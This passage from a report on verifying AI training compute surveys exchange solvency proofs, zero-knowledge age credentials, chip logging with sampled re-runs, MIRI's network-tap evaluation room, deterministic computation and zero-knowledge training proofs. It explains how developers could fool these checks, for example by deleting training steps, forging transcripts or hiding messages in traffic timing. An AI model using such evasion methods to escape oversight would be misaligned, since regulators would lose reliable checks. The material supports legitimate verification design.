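Several high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs of liabilities incorrectly even before FTX collapsed, as Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) found in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*. Publishing the code, as Binance does, at least lets outsiders find such errors.

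### How many customers check

Coverage is as much a problem for exchanges as for training runs. If an exchange leaves a customer's balance out of its liabilities, its proof is still valid, and the omission will go unnoticed unless that customer checks.

Probably few customers check these reports. OKX claimed in *Our 21st Monthly Proof of Reserves Reveals USD19.8 Billion in Primary Assets* that 1.7 million customers had "viewed and verified" their assets. It had claimed more than 50 million users a year earlier, so this is at most about 3.4% of its users. The figure covers all 21 reports, and an earlier count by Rafique and Lau, in *Our Proof of Reserves 13 Months On*, included people who had only viewed the data. The share who check any one report is therefore probably much lower.

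In theory, omissions can be detected even if only a small share of customers check. If each customer has a 1% chance of checking and the exchange omits n customers at random, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99^n. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) puts this chance at about 50% for 69 omitted customers. For 500, it is below 1%.

This calculation assumes that the exchange cannot predict who will check and that one complaint is enough to expose it, but both assumptions may be wrong. Binance customers start a check by logging in to its website and opening a verification page, so the company can see who is interested. An exchange could then omit only people who have never looked. Customers also make mistakes, such as forgetting a recent trade, so the public may ignore a few complaints. In the most extreme case that Jump Crypto modelled, the exchange predicts checkers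 almost perfectly and it takes 50 complaints before anyone acts. The exchange could then cheat about 412,000 customers with a 90% chance of not being caught. Jump Crypto does not claim that these numbers are realistic, but the result depends heavily on the two assumptions.

An exchange could also show different roots to different customers. Ciattaglia and colleagues recommended publishing the root on a blockchain or having an outside auditor sign it, so that all customers check against the same one. Even then, a customer whose balance is listed wrong may be unable to prove it. Customers log in with passwords and do not sign their trades, so Dagher and colleagues saw no cryptographic way to tell a cheated customer from one making a false complaint.

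### What a valid proof leaves open

An exchange can borrow coins for the day of the proof and return them the next day. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the exchange controlled the coins at that moment. Provisions includes an optional extension that reveals whether two exchanges have used the same address, if they run their proofs at the same time. The extension does not detect coins borrowed from a private investor who publishes no proof.

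Knowing a private key is also different from owning the coins. The real owner may have lent the exchange the key, or helped it produce the proof without handing over the key. Deng and Clark note that trusted hardware could make this kind of sharing easier.

The tree covers only customers' balances, so the proof misses an exchange's other debts. The exchange may also owe money to banks, suppliers or staff, or may have pledged its coins as security for a loan. Binance's *Proof of Reserves* page states that the company has "zero debt in our capital structure", but its proof does not test this.

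Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, raised similar concerns in an *Investor Advisory* on 8 March 2023. They warned that proof-of-reserve reports by outside firms "do not provide any meaningful assurance to investors or the public". They said these reports probably leave out liabilities and borrowing, and cannot show what happens to the assets afterwards. In some engagements, the exchange's own management chooses the procedures. The advisory gives the staff's view and is not a rule. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has also cautioned investors not to treat such reports as a substitute for audits.

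Dagher and colleagues, who invented Provisions, had hoped for a more favourable reception than this. They reported that in September 2015 the US Conference of State Bank Supervisors had proposed requiring exchanges to demonstrate their solvency, preferably with cryptographic proofs.

Exchanges also struggled to keep auditors. Binance hired the South African affiliate of the accounting firm Mazars for its first report, according to Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*. Mazars then stopped serving cryptocurrency companies, which left Binance relying on customers to verify its proof, as Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency* reported. The proofs could continue without Mazars, but customers could not do an auditor's other work, such as looking for debts outside the tree.

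### Who could check a record of compute

A proof about training compute needs only the half of this system that covers liabilities. An exchange compares two hidden totals, its assets and its liabilities, but a developer compares one hidden total with a public threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. The developer has no assets to prove, so it avoids the problems with private keys and borrowed coins. Its compute total is like an exchange's liabilities, which the exchange has a motive to understate. Customers guard against this because each of them knows one entry and wants the exchange to count it in full. A compute record would need outsiders who each know part of the total and want it counted in full.

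A cloud company could publish a tree with one entry for each customer's chip use, and customers could check their entries against their bills. A small customer might object to an inflated entry, which would make it harder for the company to disguise a large training run by spreading it across thousands of other accounts. But a developer hiding a large run would have no reason to report that its own entry was missing, since it may be part of the fraud, whereas an exchange customer left out of the tree is a victim. Jump Crypto suggests that regulators could send undercover auditors to exchanges as ordinary customers. Undercover customers at a cloud company would catch careless or random omissions, but not one made as a favour to a particular developer.

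A better arrangement would be for the developer to publish the tree and for cloud companies to check the entries for the computing they sold. They have contracts and invoices, so they could prove that an entry was wrong, which an exchange's customer often cannot do. There are few enough of them that a law could require every one to check, so the developer would gain nothing by predicting who would. With so few entries, a plain sum tree might show one cloud company exactly how much a rival had sold, so the developer would need to hide the sums, as Provisions does. Unlike an exchange's customer, who may lose their savings if they are left out of the tree, a cloud company loses nothing when a developer omits computing that the developer has already paid for, so it would check only because the law required it. That legal duty would not cover developers that own their data centres.

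Chip sellers could help with those developers by checking that an inventory includes every chip they delivered. But they don't know how long the chips ran, and they may lose track of chips that the buyer resells. They also have a commercial reason not to upset a large buyer.

Power suppliers have the strongest motive to measure accurately, because they lose money if a meter reads too low. Their meters keep running whether or not the developer declares a training run. But a meter cannot separate electricity used for training from electricity used for cooling or answering users' questions, and a data centre with its own generators may buy little from a supplier.

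An exchange can raise its reserves for a day to look solvent, but a developer cannot return compute it has already used. If a developer had to commit to new entries every week and could never remove old ones, it would gain little by preparing for a particular inspection date. The developer could still book a run to an affiliated company and leave that run out of the tree, much as an exchange can keep a loan off its list of customer balances.

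## Age verification without revealing identity

A cryptocurrency exchange writes its own list of debts, so outsiders have to check it. Proving a person's age is easier because a government already holds their date of birth and can sign it. A website that must keep out minors only needs to know whether a person is at least 18. Many sites find out by asking for a scan of an identity document, and these scans leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that 70,000 users may have had their government IDs exposed (Kaviani and Setty, 2026, *Vega*).

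An anonymous credential is a signed document whose holder can prove facts from it without revealing who they are. Ideally, nobody can tell that two such proofs came from the same person.

### From the issuer to the phone

Digital driving licences and the European Union's proof of age both use mdoc, an international format for identity documents on phones. Suppose Marta, born on 3 May 1990, applies for one of these documents.

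1. Her phone creates a pair of keys in its secure element, a protected chip. It sends the public key to the issuer and keeps the private key inside the chip.
2. The issuer confirms who she is and fills in the fields, such as her name and date of birth. It adds a random number to each field and hashes the two together.
3. The issuer puts all the hashes in a list, along with the phone's public key and an expiry date. It signs the list with ECDSA, a signature method that governments and phones already use.
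4. The phone stores the list, the signature, the fields and the random numbers.

As in a commitment, the random numbers stop anyone who sees the list from finding her date of birth by trial and error.

The simplest way to use the credential is selective disclosure. The site sends a fresh random number, which Marta's phone signs with its private key. The phone then sends the signed list and a single field, such as one stating that she is over 18, with that field's own random number. As *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes, the site checks the issuer's signature on the list and then checks that the field's hash is in the list. It also checks the phone's signature against the public key in the list. The site never sees Marta's name or date of birth.

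### How a reused signature links visits

The phone sends the same list and the same issuer's signature every time, so together they work like a serial number, even if the credential contains no name. If Marta visits a wine shop and a gambling site, the two companies can compare their records and see that they had the same visitor. If the issuer kept a copy of the credential, it can link the visits to Marta's name. Hiding the signature alone would not help, because the hashes and the phone's public key also stay the same.

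One remedy is for the issuer to provide a batch of credentials, each with its own key and random numbers, so that the phone can use each one only once. Sites can no longer link visits by comparing signatures, but the issuer still can, because it signed every credential in the batch. In slides on the EU's planned identity wallets, the cryptographer Lehmann calls batches "expensive & cumbersome" and argues that they fail the unlinkability requirement in EU law. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the EU's own architecture document for the wallets, which concludes that linking by the issuer "cannot be fully eliminated" with salted hashes (hashes with random numbers mixed in), and that zero-knowledge proofs are the only viable remedy.

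### Proving the signature without showing it

With a zero-knowledge presentation, Marta's phone sends neither the list nor the signature. It proves that it knows a list, a signature and a date of birth that pass these checks:

- The issuer's public key verifies the signature on the list.
- The date of birth, with its random number, hashes to the right entry in the list.
- That date is at least 18 years before today.
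- The credential has not expired.
- The phone key in the list verifies a signature on the random number that the site has just sent.

The site supplies or already knows the issuer's public key, today's date, the age limit and the random number. Everything else stays hidden, and the phone generates each proof with new randomness, so two proofs have nothing in common that would identify Marta. Even if the site and the issuer pooled all their records, they could not use the proofs to link her visits. They could still link them in other ways, such as by her internet address or an account she logs in to.

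Cryptographers had already designed signatures that make such proofs easy, including the BBS family. But Matteo Frigo and colleagues explain that these don't fit the existing documents or meet the requirement to tie a credential to a phone. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), Frigo and abhi shelat, both of Google, instead showed how to prove possession of an ordinary ECDSA signature quickly enough for a phone, so issuers don't have to change anything.

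Their system, Longfellow, first turns the checks into a circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that gives zero only if every check passes. It then combines two older methods, sumcheck and Ligero. Sumcheck is an exchange of messages in which the verifier's random challenges reduce a claim about the whole circuit to a claim about a few values. It is fast, but its messages would leak information about Marta's data. The phone therefore commits to the messages without showing them, and uses Ligero to prove in zero knowledge that a verifier would have accepted them. This saves work because the messages are much shorter than the circuit. For hashing, the combination is roughly 20 times faster than Ligero alone, according to a comparison by eid-privacy (2025).

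The same comparison covers a full presentation, including both signatures, the age check and a check that the issuer has not revoked the credential. A Pixel 6 Pro phone takes 1.17 seconds to produce a proof of about 300 kilobytes and 0.68 seconds to verify it. The developers have since made the system faster. Google's *Benchmarks* page, updated in October 2025, reports less than 17 milliseconds to prove possession of one signature, but on a Mac M4 and without the rest of the credential.

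Longfellow also needs no secret random numbers at setup, unlike Binance's first zero-knowledge system. Crescent, a rival from Microsoft, does need them, and its setup parameters take up 500 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes. Vega, a newer system by Kaviani and Setty, avoids this setup too and is faster than Longfellow. It produces a 108-kilobyte proof in 92 milliseconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors, where Longfellow would take about half a second by their comparison. On a single processor, Vega is only about twice as fast. Frigo and colleagues reply that Vega's security proof lacks a traditional feature. They also point out that Longfellow relies only on a standard hash function, which matters to governments and companies preparing for quantum computers.

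When Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat presented *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, Google Wallet already used Longfellow to let people prove their age to the dating app Bumble. Google published the code in July 2025, as Stapelberg (2025) announced in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*. In September 2026 it donated the library to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe, according to Shelat (2026), *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*. The specification, *Longfellow ZK* (2026), is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that may change before it becomes a standard.

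### The European Union's app

The European Commission publishes a blueprint, with open-source code, for an age-verification app that member states can adapt. Users download the app and obtain a proof of age from a national electronic ID, a passport or identity card, a banking app, or in person at a place such as a post office. The Commission's *Blueprint for an age verification solution to help protect minors online* says that the user's link with the provider of the proof "is cut" after this step.

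The European Commission was slow to deliver the technology this promise depends on. An early requirements document, *ANNEX 2*, stated only that the solution "SHOULD" use salted hashes and zero-knowledge proofs. When the blueprint came out in July 2025, the Commission promised to add the proofs later, for "the highest level of privacy protection". It released a second version in October. Its timeline now lists zero-knowledge technology as part of the solution from that release, but its announcement at the time described adding it as ongoing work, due by the end of the year. The Commission expected the first national apps in early 2026.

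On 15 April 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and digital chief Henna Virkkunen declared the app "technically ready" and said it used zero-knowledge proofs, according to *EU leaders unveil privacy-focused app to tackle age checks and online risks* in The Brussels Times. But Biometric Update reported that the proofs were ready to activate only on Android. iPhone users would initially receive batches of single-use credentials, which do not prevent the issuer from linking their uses.

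Two weeks later the Commission urged member states to make the app available everywhere before the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges fast roll-out of age verification app to protect minors online* (2026). In August it made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory way to present a credential, with a plain mdoc as the fallback. The European Commission's technical portal, *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, still listed France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as piloting the solution during 2026 "before making it available". The EU therefore has a detailed specification and seven national pilots, but the app is not yet in everyday use across the bloc.

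Falling back to a plain mdoc weakens the user's privacy because the app also sends the signature, which the issuer can recognise. If a site can trigger the fallback just by not supporting the proofs, one that wants to track users can choose not to support them.

Adoption in the general identity wallets is more tentative. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites an EU specification that defines Longfellow as a proof type, but Longfellow is optional in the Android wallet library.

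Security reviewers have found more problems in the software than in the mathematics. Three reviews of Longfellow, including one by the security firm Trail of Bits, raised no issues with the proof scheme, according to Frigo and colleagues. Trail of Bits did find high-severity problems elsewhere, which the developers have corrected, according to eid-privacy. Kaviani and Setty describe code that reads a credential's fields inside a proof as a major source of bugs, and Vega avoids most such code.

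The app needs its own review, because even a perfect proof library cannot protect data that the app stores insecurely. humanxai's *The EU Age Verification App* (2026) reported in April that researchers had already identified vulnerabilities in the app. That month, the European Commission (2026) recommended that countries have independent third parties scrutinise their apps.

### France's legal duty of double anonymity

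France has made minimal disclosure a legal requirement. Under a law of May 2024, the media regulator Arcom sets technical standards for age checks on pornographic sites. The standard that Arcom (2024) adopted that October requires every system to protect the user's data from the site, the provider of the proof and other parties involved. The provider must also be independent of the sites. In systems with "double anonymity", which must meet stricter confidentiality requirements, the site must not learn who the user is and the provider must not learn which site the user visits.

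The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had already helped to build a working demonstration of such a system, which served as a reference for the standard, according to its *Délibération n° 2024-067 du 26 septembre 2024* (2024). Since 11 April 2025, sites have had to offer at least one method with double anonymity, according to *Age verification in France*, a guide by Shufti, which sells identity checks. Shufti puts the maximum penalties at €150,000 or 2% of worldwide turnover.

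Single-use credentials could keep the provider from learning about a user's visit to a site, as long as the provider and the site never compare records. A zero-knowledge proof would protect the user even if they did.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, the AI Office can demand the compute total itself from developers. A compute rule modeled on France's age-verification rule would require the regulator to accept a proof instead of the total.

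### Borrowed phones, missing documents and approved devices

If the credential is tied to a phone's secure element, a stranger who copies Marta's credential can't use it, because they can't sign the site's random number with her phone's key. But her younger brother can still borrow the phone. An EU official quoted in Geo News' *EU says age-check app 'ready' in push to protect children online* (2026) accepted that a child might ask an "older sister" for help, but said the aim was to prevent "unintended exposure", not to police people. This is a reasonable defence of a check on casual access, but not of a ban that children are determined to evade.

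Privacy makes organised abuse harder to detect. An adult could run a service that answers age checks for paying strangers, and a site could not tell from the proofs that a thousand visitors were using the same phone. Issuing credentials in batches would limit how often one person could do this, because the issuer would notice repeated requests for more. A compute regulator should not want proofs to be unlinkable in this way. Each proof would have to identify the model it covers, or a developer could reuse the record of a small run for a large one.

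*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of adult websites in Europe, found most age-verification methods largely ineffective in practice, including estimating age from faces and combining document scans with selfies.

People without identity documents need another way to get a credential. Banking apps and post offices help those whom a bank or a clerk can identify. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) describes a teenager without a driving licence who connects a bank account or school record, or whose parent vouches for him. These fallbacks include more people, but they also change what the issuer knows. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes how an issuer could base a credential on an age estimate from a selfie. The proof would be just as valid as one based on a passport, even if the estimate was wrong. A site can refuse issuers it doesn't trust, but that again excludes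 people without identity documents.

Device checks can also exclude people. According to Mysterium VPN, which sells online privacy tools, critics objected that the EU app relied on Google's Play Integrity service, which effectively locked out alternative versions of Android. Without device checks, however, an issuer might mistake a program imitating a phone for a real one and sign a key that anyone can copy. Under the August revision of the EU blueprint, the issuer verifies the app's integrity when it issues the credential. This leaves open who decides which devices count as genuine. If Google or Apple decides, a public service depends on a private company's approval.

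### More and more things to prove

Private proofs make each age check less intrusive, which also makes it easier to demand more checks. Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that in September 2026 the Commission proposed extending age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with the EU's identity wallets as the long-term method. *ZKP’s Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* reports that about half of US states already have some kind of online age-verification law. Its main criticism is that supporters treat zero-knowledge proofs as a complete solution.

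Supporters reply that sites will check ages anyway, and that a proof is better than a passport scan. "We don't want platforms to scan our passport or face," Virkkunen said. She is right about any single check, but critics worry about the number of checks. Zero-knowledge proofs cannot limit that number, because they work equally well for necessary and unnecessary questions. A limit has to come from law, such as a list of the questions sites may ask.

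### The missing issuer for compute

Age proofs work because a trusted issuer already knows a person's date of birth and has signed it. The issuer has little reason to lie about Marta's date of birth, and it recorded the date without knowing which websites would later check it. The zero-knowledge proof only shows the site that the signed date meets the age requirement, without revealing anything else.

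No organization today issues a signed statement of how much compute a training run used, and a developer's signature on its own total would not be enough. Compute proofs therefore require creating a trusted source first, such as signed cloud records or chips that sign statements about their own work.

Compute statements have no existing format to accommodate, so their issuer could choose one that suits the proof. Longfellow had to accept documents that governments already issue, and eid-privacy notes that the credential format therefore accounts for the largest part of its computation. If the issuer of compute statements signed a Pedersen commitment to the total, the developer could show the commitment and its signature openly, and would then need only a range proof like the one in the three-workload example.

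## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

Without a trusted issuer, the chips that carry out a training run could provide evidence about it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that data-centre chips occasionally log part of the model they are training. Inspectors would later re-run short stretches of the training the developer reported and check whether the results match what the chips logged. The only cryptography this strictly needs is hashing and signatures.

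### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide its weights among many. Each chip holds a shard of millions or billions of numbers, which change at every training step. Shavit's scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip, copies the shard to the developer's storage and records its hash. If the developer could predict these moments, it could swap in fake weights beforehand.
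2. The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings, including the seed for any random choices, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. The developer gives the inspectors hashes of its transcripts and states which transcript accounts for each logged shard.
4. The inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
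5. They choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world, loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the result of the re-run, and the bars measure the distance between them. The tolerance ε is there because even an honest re-run comes out slightly different. If the transcript holds up, the same cluster can count the operations it describes and report only whether the total was at most 10^25.

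The logged shards help against "phantom computations", the made-up but consistent records that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn about. A developer could invent a transcript for a run that never happened, but re-running it would also have to produce the values the chips actually held. A shard has too many possible values for an invented transcript to match it by chance.

Shavit adapted the re-running step from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that a model's trainer could prove ownership. A thief who had copied only the finished weights would not have the checkpoints that led to them. Later papers showed that a forger could produce false records that passed the original check. A related method, proof-of-training-data, is meant to show which data produced a given set of weights.

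Jia and colleagues considered a thief who has to invent a training history. A regulator faces a harder opponent, because a developer knows the true history and only needs to alter it. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the original run cost. Shavit defined what a secure protocol would have to achieve against such a developer, but left finding one as an open problem.

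Three partial defences are available. The rules could require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could present one run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as several smaller runs, each below the threshold and each starting from the previous one's final weights. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, so the data does not exist in advance. Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

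*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs and reported minimal overhead for the trainer. Its largest test was at the 2-billion-parameter scale, about 1/200 the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction a of the segments in a transcript is false. A randomly chosen check misses the false ones with probability 1 − a. If the checks are independent, the chance that k of them all miss is

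(1 − a)^k

With 1,000 checks, the chance of missing every false segment is about 0.00004 when 1% of the segments are false, and about 0.37 when 0.1% are. Reducing the second figure to 0.05 takes about 3,000 checks. The same calculation applies to exchange customers who check their balances, except that here the inspector can choose the sample and the developer cannot predict it. For a given fraction of false segments, a run ten times longer needs no more checks, because the formula does not depend on the run's length.

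Re-running a given number of segments takes more computation when each segment is longer. A run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 10,000 segments. Re-running 1,000 of them repeats a tenth of the training, or 10^24 FLOP for a run at the European threshold. With a checkpoint after every step, re-running 1,000 segments would repeat only a thousandth of the training, but the developer would have to store a million checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes.

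The formula is also less reassuring for a compute threshold than it looks, because a developer can hide a lot of compute by falsifying very few segments. Suppose the run really took 1.4 million steps and the developer deletes 400,000 consecutive steps from the transcript. About 10,000 segments remain, and only the one that spans the gap is false. Checking a thousand segments at random would miss it about 90% of the time.

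Inspectors therefore shouldn't rely on random checks alone. They should check the largest jumps between checkpoints first, because the weights would normally move much further across the gap left by the deleted steps than across an ordinary segment. Shavit suggests that the developer may have to disclose the distances between checkpoints to help inspectors choose, and could prove them with a small zero-knowledge proof. The chips' logs also help, because every logged shard needs a transcript that leads to it, and the shortened transcript doesn't lead to shards logged during the deleted steps.

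Shavit uses similar reasoning to work out how many chips to inspect. For a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes that each chip logs a shard about once every ten days. Shavit estimates that covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

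These figures guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a shard logged before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors can compensate by halving the threshold they test for. They also need a complete list of chips, which is a separate problem.

### Network taps and an evaluation room

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes moving the logging off the AI chips. Naci Cankaya wrote its 2026 system overview with rival states such as the United States and China in mind, neither of which would trust chips made by the other. The overview is a working draft, and central parts of the system still need engineering and testing by attackers.

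The evidence comes from network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. A simple optical tap is made of glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes down a second fibre. A small device with fixed circuits and no software then hashes the copied traffic in groups of packets. The verifier receives the hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic and a list of what each part of it was.

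The verifier can later choose some of the hashes at random. The developer must bring the matching data into an evaluation room inside its own data centre, whose only outside network connections are tightly controlled links for challenges and results. The room has at least three computers: one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the computation and tests whether it obeyed the rules. They release a result only if all agree.

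If the record passes every check, the result needs to contain only the hashes that the computers checked. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the developer fails outright. If the re-run gives a different output, someone has to investigate, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault.

Only hashes and results leave the facility, and each side needs a reason to believe that nothing else does. The verifier supplies the taps, so the developer receives a copy of everything the taps send and recomputes the hashes. The developer also converts the light signal to electricity and back before passing it on, and can vary the timing, so that a tap cannot hide a message in the brightness or timing of the light. The verifier gets a copy of the forwarded signal to check that the developer has not changed it.

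Shavit's version requires more trust. Both sides must trust the same cluster, and the inspectors must trust the chipmaker to approve only firmware that logs properly. In MIRI's design, each side trusts the electronics it supplied or chose. Both can inspect the glass splitters and one-way links, which contain no logic that could conceal tampering. Both sides still depend on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from bypassing the taps. Cankaya avoids a shared trusted chip because arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

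Re-running AI workloads requires fast chips, which are too complex to trust fully. In Cankaya's solution, a small trusted device gives the fast chips the inputs but not the developer's claimed output. A compromised chip then cannot copy the claimed output and has to do the computation to match it.

The design is better developed for inference (running a finished model) than for training. For inference, a tap can surround a group of a few hundred chips and monitor the text going in and out. During training, chips constantly exchange huge quantities of intermediate numbers, so the taps would have to surround up to an entire cluster or handle much faster traffic, probably by sampling it. In a discussion of MIRI's draft, Cankaya recommended starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. In the meantime, this would leave out verification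 of training itself, which is the main thing a rule about training compute needs.

Cankaya's tentative plan B is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which would make the evaluation room unnecessary. These proofs already seem to take little enough compute to be practical for sampled inference. MIRI estimates that 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A separate 2026 proposal combines taps and sampling with zero-knowledge proofs for training.

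### Why a re-run gives different numbers

Computers round the results of floating-point operations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

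AI chips split long sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results. The order of addition affects the result, and it depends on the chip model, the software version and the number of inputs the chip processes together, known as the batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that moving between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. An inspector who knows the conditions can predict these differences unless the software uses atomic additions, in which parts of a chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

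In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences build up. Even the smallest difference changes the hash of the result. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that a hash mismatch "proves nothing" about whether someone tampered with a trained model.

One response is to accept results that are close enough, as Shavit does. *OVIG* also uses an empirical boundary for acceptable differences, and pays the company doing the training only if every sampled interval stays within it. This may be good enough for checking a compute threshold, because a tolerance that could hide a small change in the settings is unlikely by itself to hide 400,000 extra steps. But a forger can exploit the tolerance, and the forged proof-of-learning records show that this kind of check can fail against a deliberate attack.

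MIRI's design needs re-runs to reproduce results exactly. If the three computers in the evaluation room produced slightly different numbers, every check could end in a dispute. A developer could also use unexplained differences to hide messages in its traffic or conceal extra work. Exact re-runs would also ease the storage problem, because a developer could keep only hashes of intermediate states and regenerate the states when inspectors asked for them.

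### What determinism costs

A computation is deterministic if it always gives identical results under the same conditions. Cankaya showed that ordinary inference software can already be deterministic without slowing down, as long as it avoids atomic additions. The developer has to record the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. With this information, Cankaya's program used an ordinary processor to reproduce, bit for bit, the internal numbers that a small language model produced on four types of Nvidia chip. The program was far too slow to run a service, but fast enough for occasional checks.

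Making the results the same for every batch size slows computation more. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released software for this in 2025, but reports differ on how much it slows things down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the throughput loss at about 61.5%, falling to about 34.35% after others improved the software, while Cankaya gives about 20% for the original version. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required identical results reduced the output of a server handling eleven requests from 931 to 415 tokens per second. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 model.

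All of these figures are for inference, and Cankaya did not test training. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, and this backward step often uses atomic additions. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode reduces throughput by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, one of the main parts of a language model. The paper's scheduling method makes the deterministic backward step up to 1.28 times faster.

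It would be hard to persuade developers to accept a loss of that size across a whole training run. MIRI expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping overhead below 10%, and ideally below 1%. But companies also want determinism for their own reasons, such as finding faults and keeping training stable, and *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. If a developer already trains this way, exact re-runs require little extra work beyond keeping the records and repeating the sampled steps.

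A reader of MIRI's draft objected that exact re-runs require every part of the system to behave identically each time, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and the handling of data. One software update could break them, and developers might move serious work to unmonitored chips to avoid the trouble. Cankaya replied that determinism is normal for inference. The reader agreed but maintained that training is harder, because each step depends on the previous one and so checking a sample of steps would take too much computation. Checkpoints allow a re-run to start in the middle, so this objection is about the cost of storing them. The objection about exact reproduction is stronger, since nobody has demonstrated exact replay by an outside inspector for a training run anywhere near the European threshold.

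### Secrets confined to a room

Re-running parts of a training run requires putting the weights and data on computers that are secured against leaks. In MIRI's design, one of these computers belongs to the verifier. A corrupt guard or a hidden transmitter could still expose the weights or data, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would give the verifier nothing from which to work out the weights.

MIRI cites an arms control precedent called CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only whether a warhead passed. The evaluation room may need only three racks of computers, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre, but it must leak almost nothing. The verifier could even get one bit of information out by having its computer give a wrong answer and block the result, so the two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to allow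 before investigating.

The hashes can reveal information too. In Shavit's version, the developer gives inspectors a sequence of hashes of its training examples, so they can count the hashes and estimate the dataset's size. Unless the hashes include secret random numbers, inspectors could also test whether a particular book or web page was in the data. Using commitments under a Merkle root would fix both problems with little extra computation.

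Keeping the transcript creates a security risk. The developer has to store its data, settings and checkpoints until the inspectors have finished with them, and anyone who stole a copy would get the model and learn how to make it.

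## Zero-knowledge proofs of training built so far

A zero-knowledge proof of training could replace the guarded room. Researchers have built several such systems since 2023, but each either works only for models much smaller than those compute rules target or proves a narrower claim than that the training run happened as described. This is partly because proof systems cannot directly use the arithmetic that AI chips use.

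### Turning a training step into equations

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model computes its outputs for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the training program works out how each weight contributed to the errors. It then updates the weights. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, write all of this as equations between matrices, which are grids of numbers. For a single layer, the equations look like this:

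Z = A · W

E = Z − Y

G = Aᵀ · E

W′ = W − η · G

The first line is the forward pass, where A holds the inputs, W the weights and Z the outputs. The second line subtracts the correct answers, Y, from the outputs to give the errors, E. The third line multiplies Aᵀ (A with its rows and columns swapped) by the errors to give the gradient, G, which measures how strongly each weight affected the error. The last line moves each weight against its gradient, and the learning rate, η, controls how far. With more layers, each layer also passes its errors back to the one before it, which takes another matrix product.

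These equations contain only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which suits proof systems. But the systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, which contains only the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and anything larger wraps around. In *zkLLMPoT*, p is about 2^255. A finite field has no decimals, so the developer has to convert every number to fixed point by multiplying it by a constant and rounding to a whole number.

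Sun and colleagues multiply by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.1 becomes 6,554. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 then gives 6,554², or 42,954,916, which has been scaled up twice. To scale it back down, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder:

42,954,916 = 65,536 × 655 + 28,836

The answer is 655, which stands for about 0.00999 instead of 0.01. The prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 65,535. Otherwise it could choose almost any quotient and make up the difference with a huge remainder.

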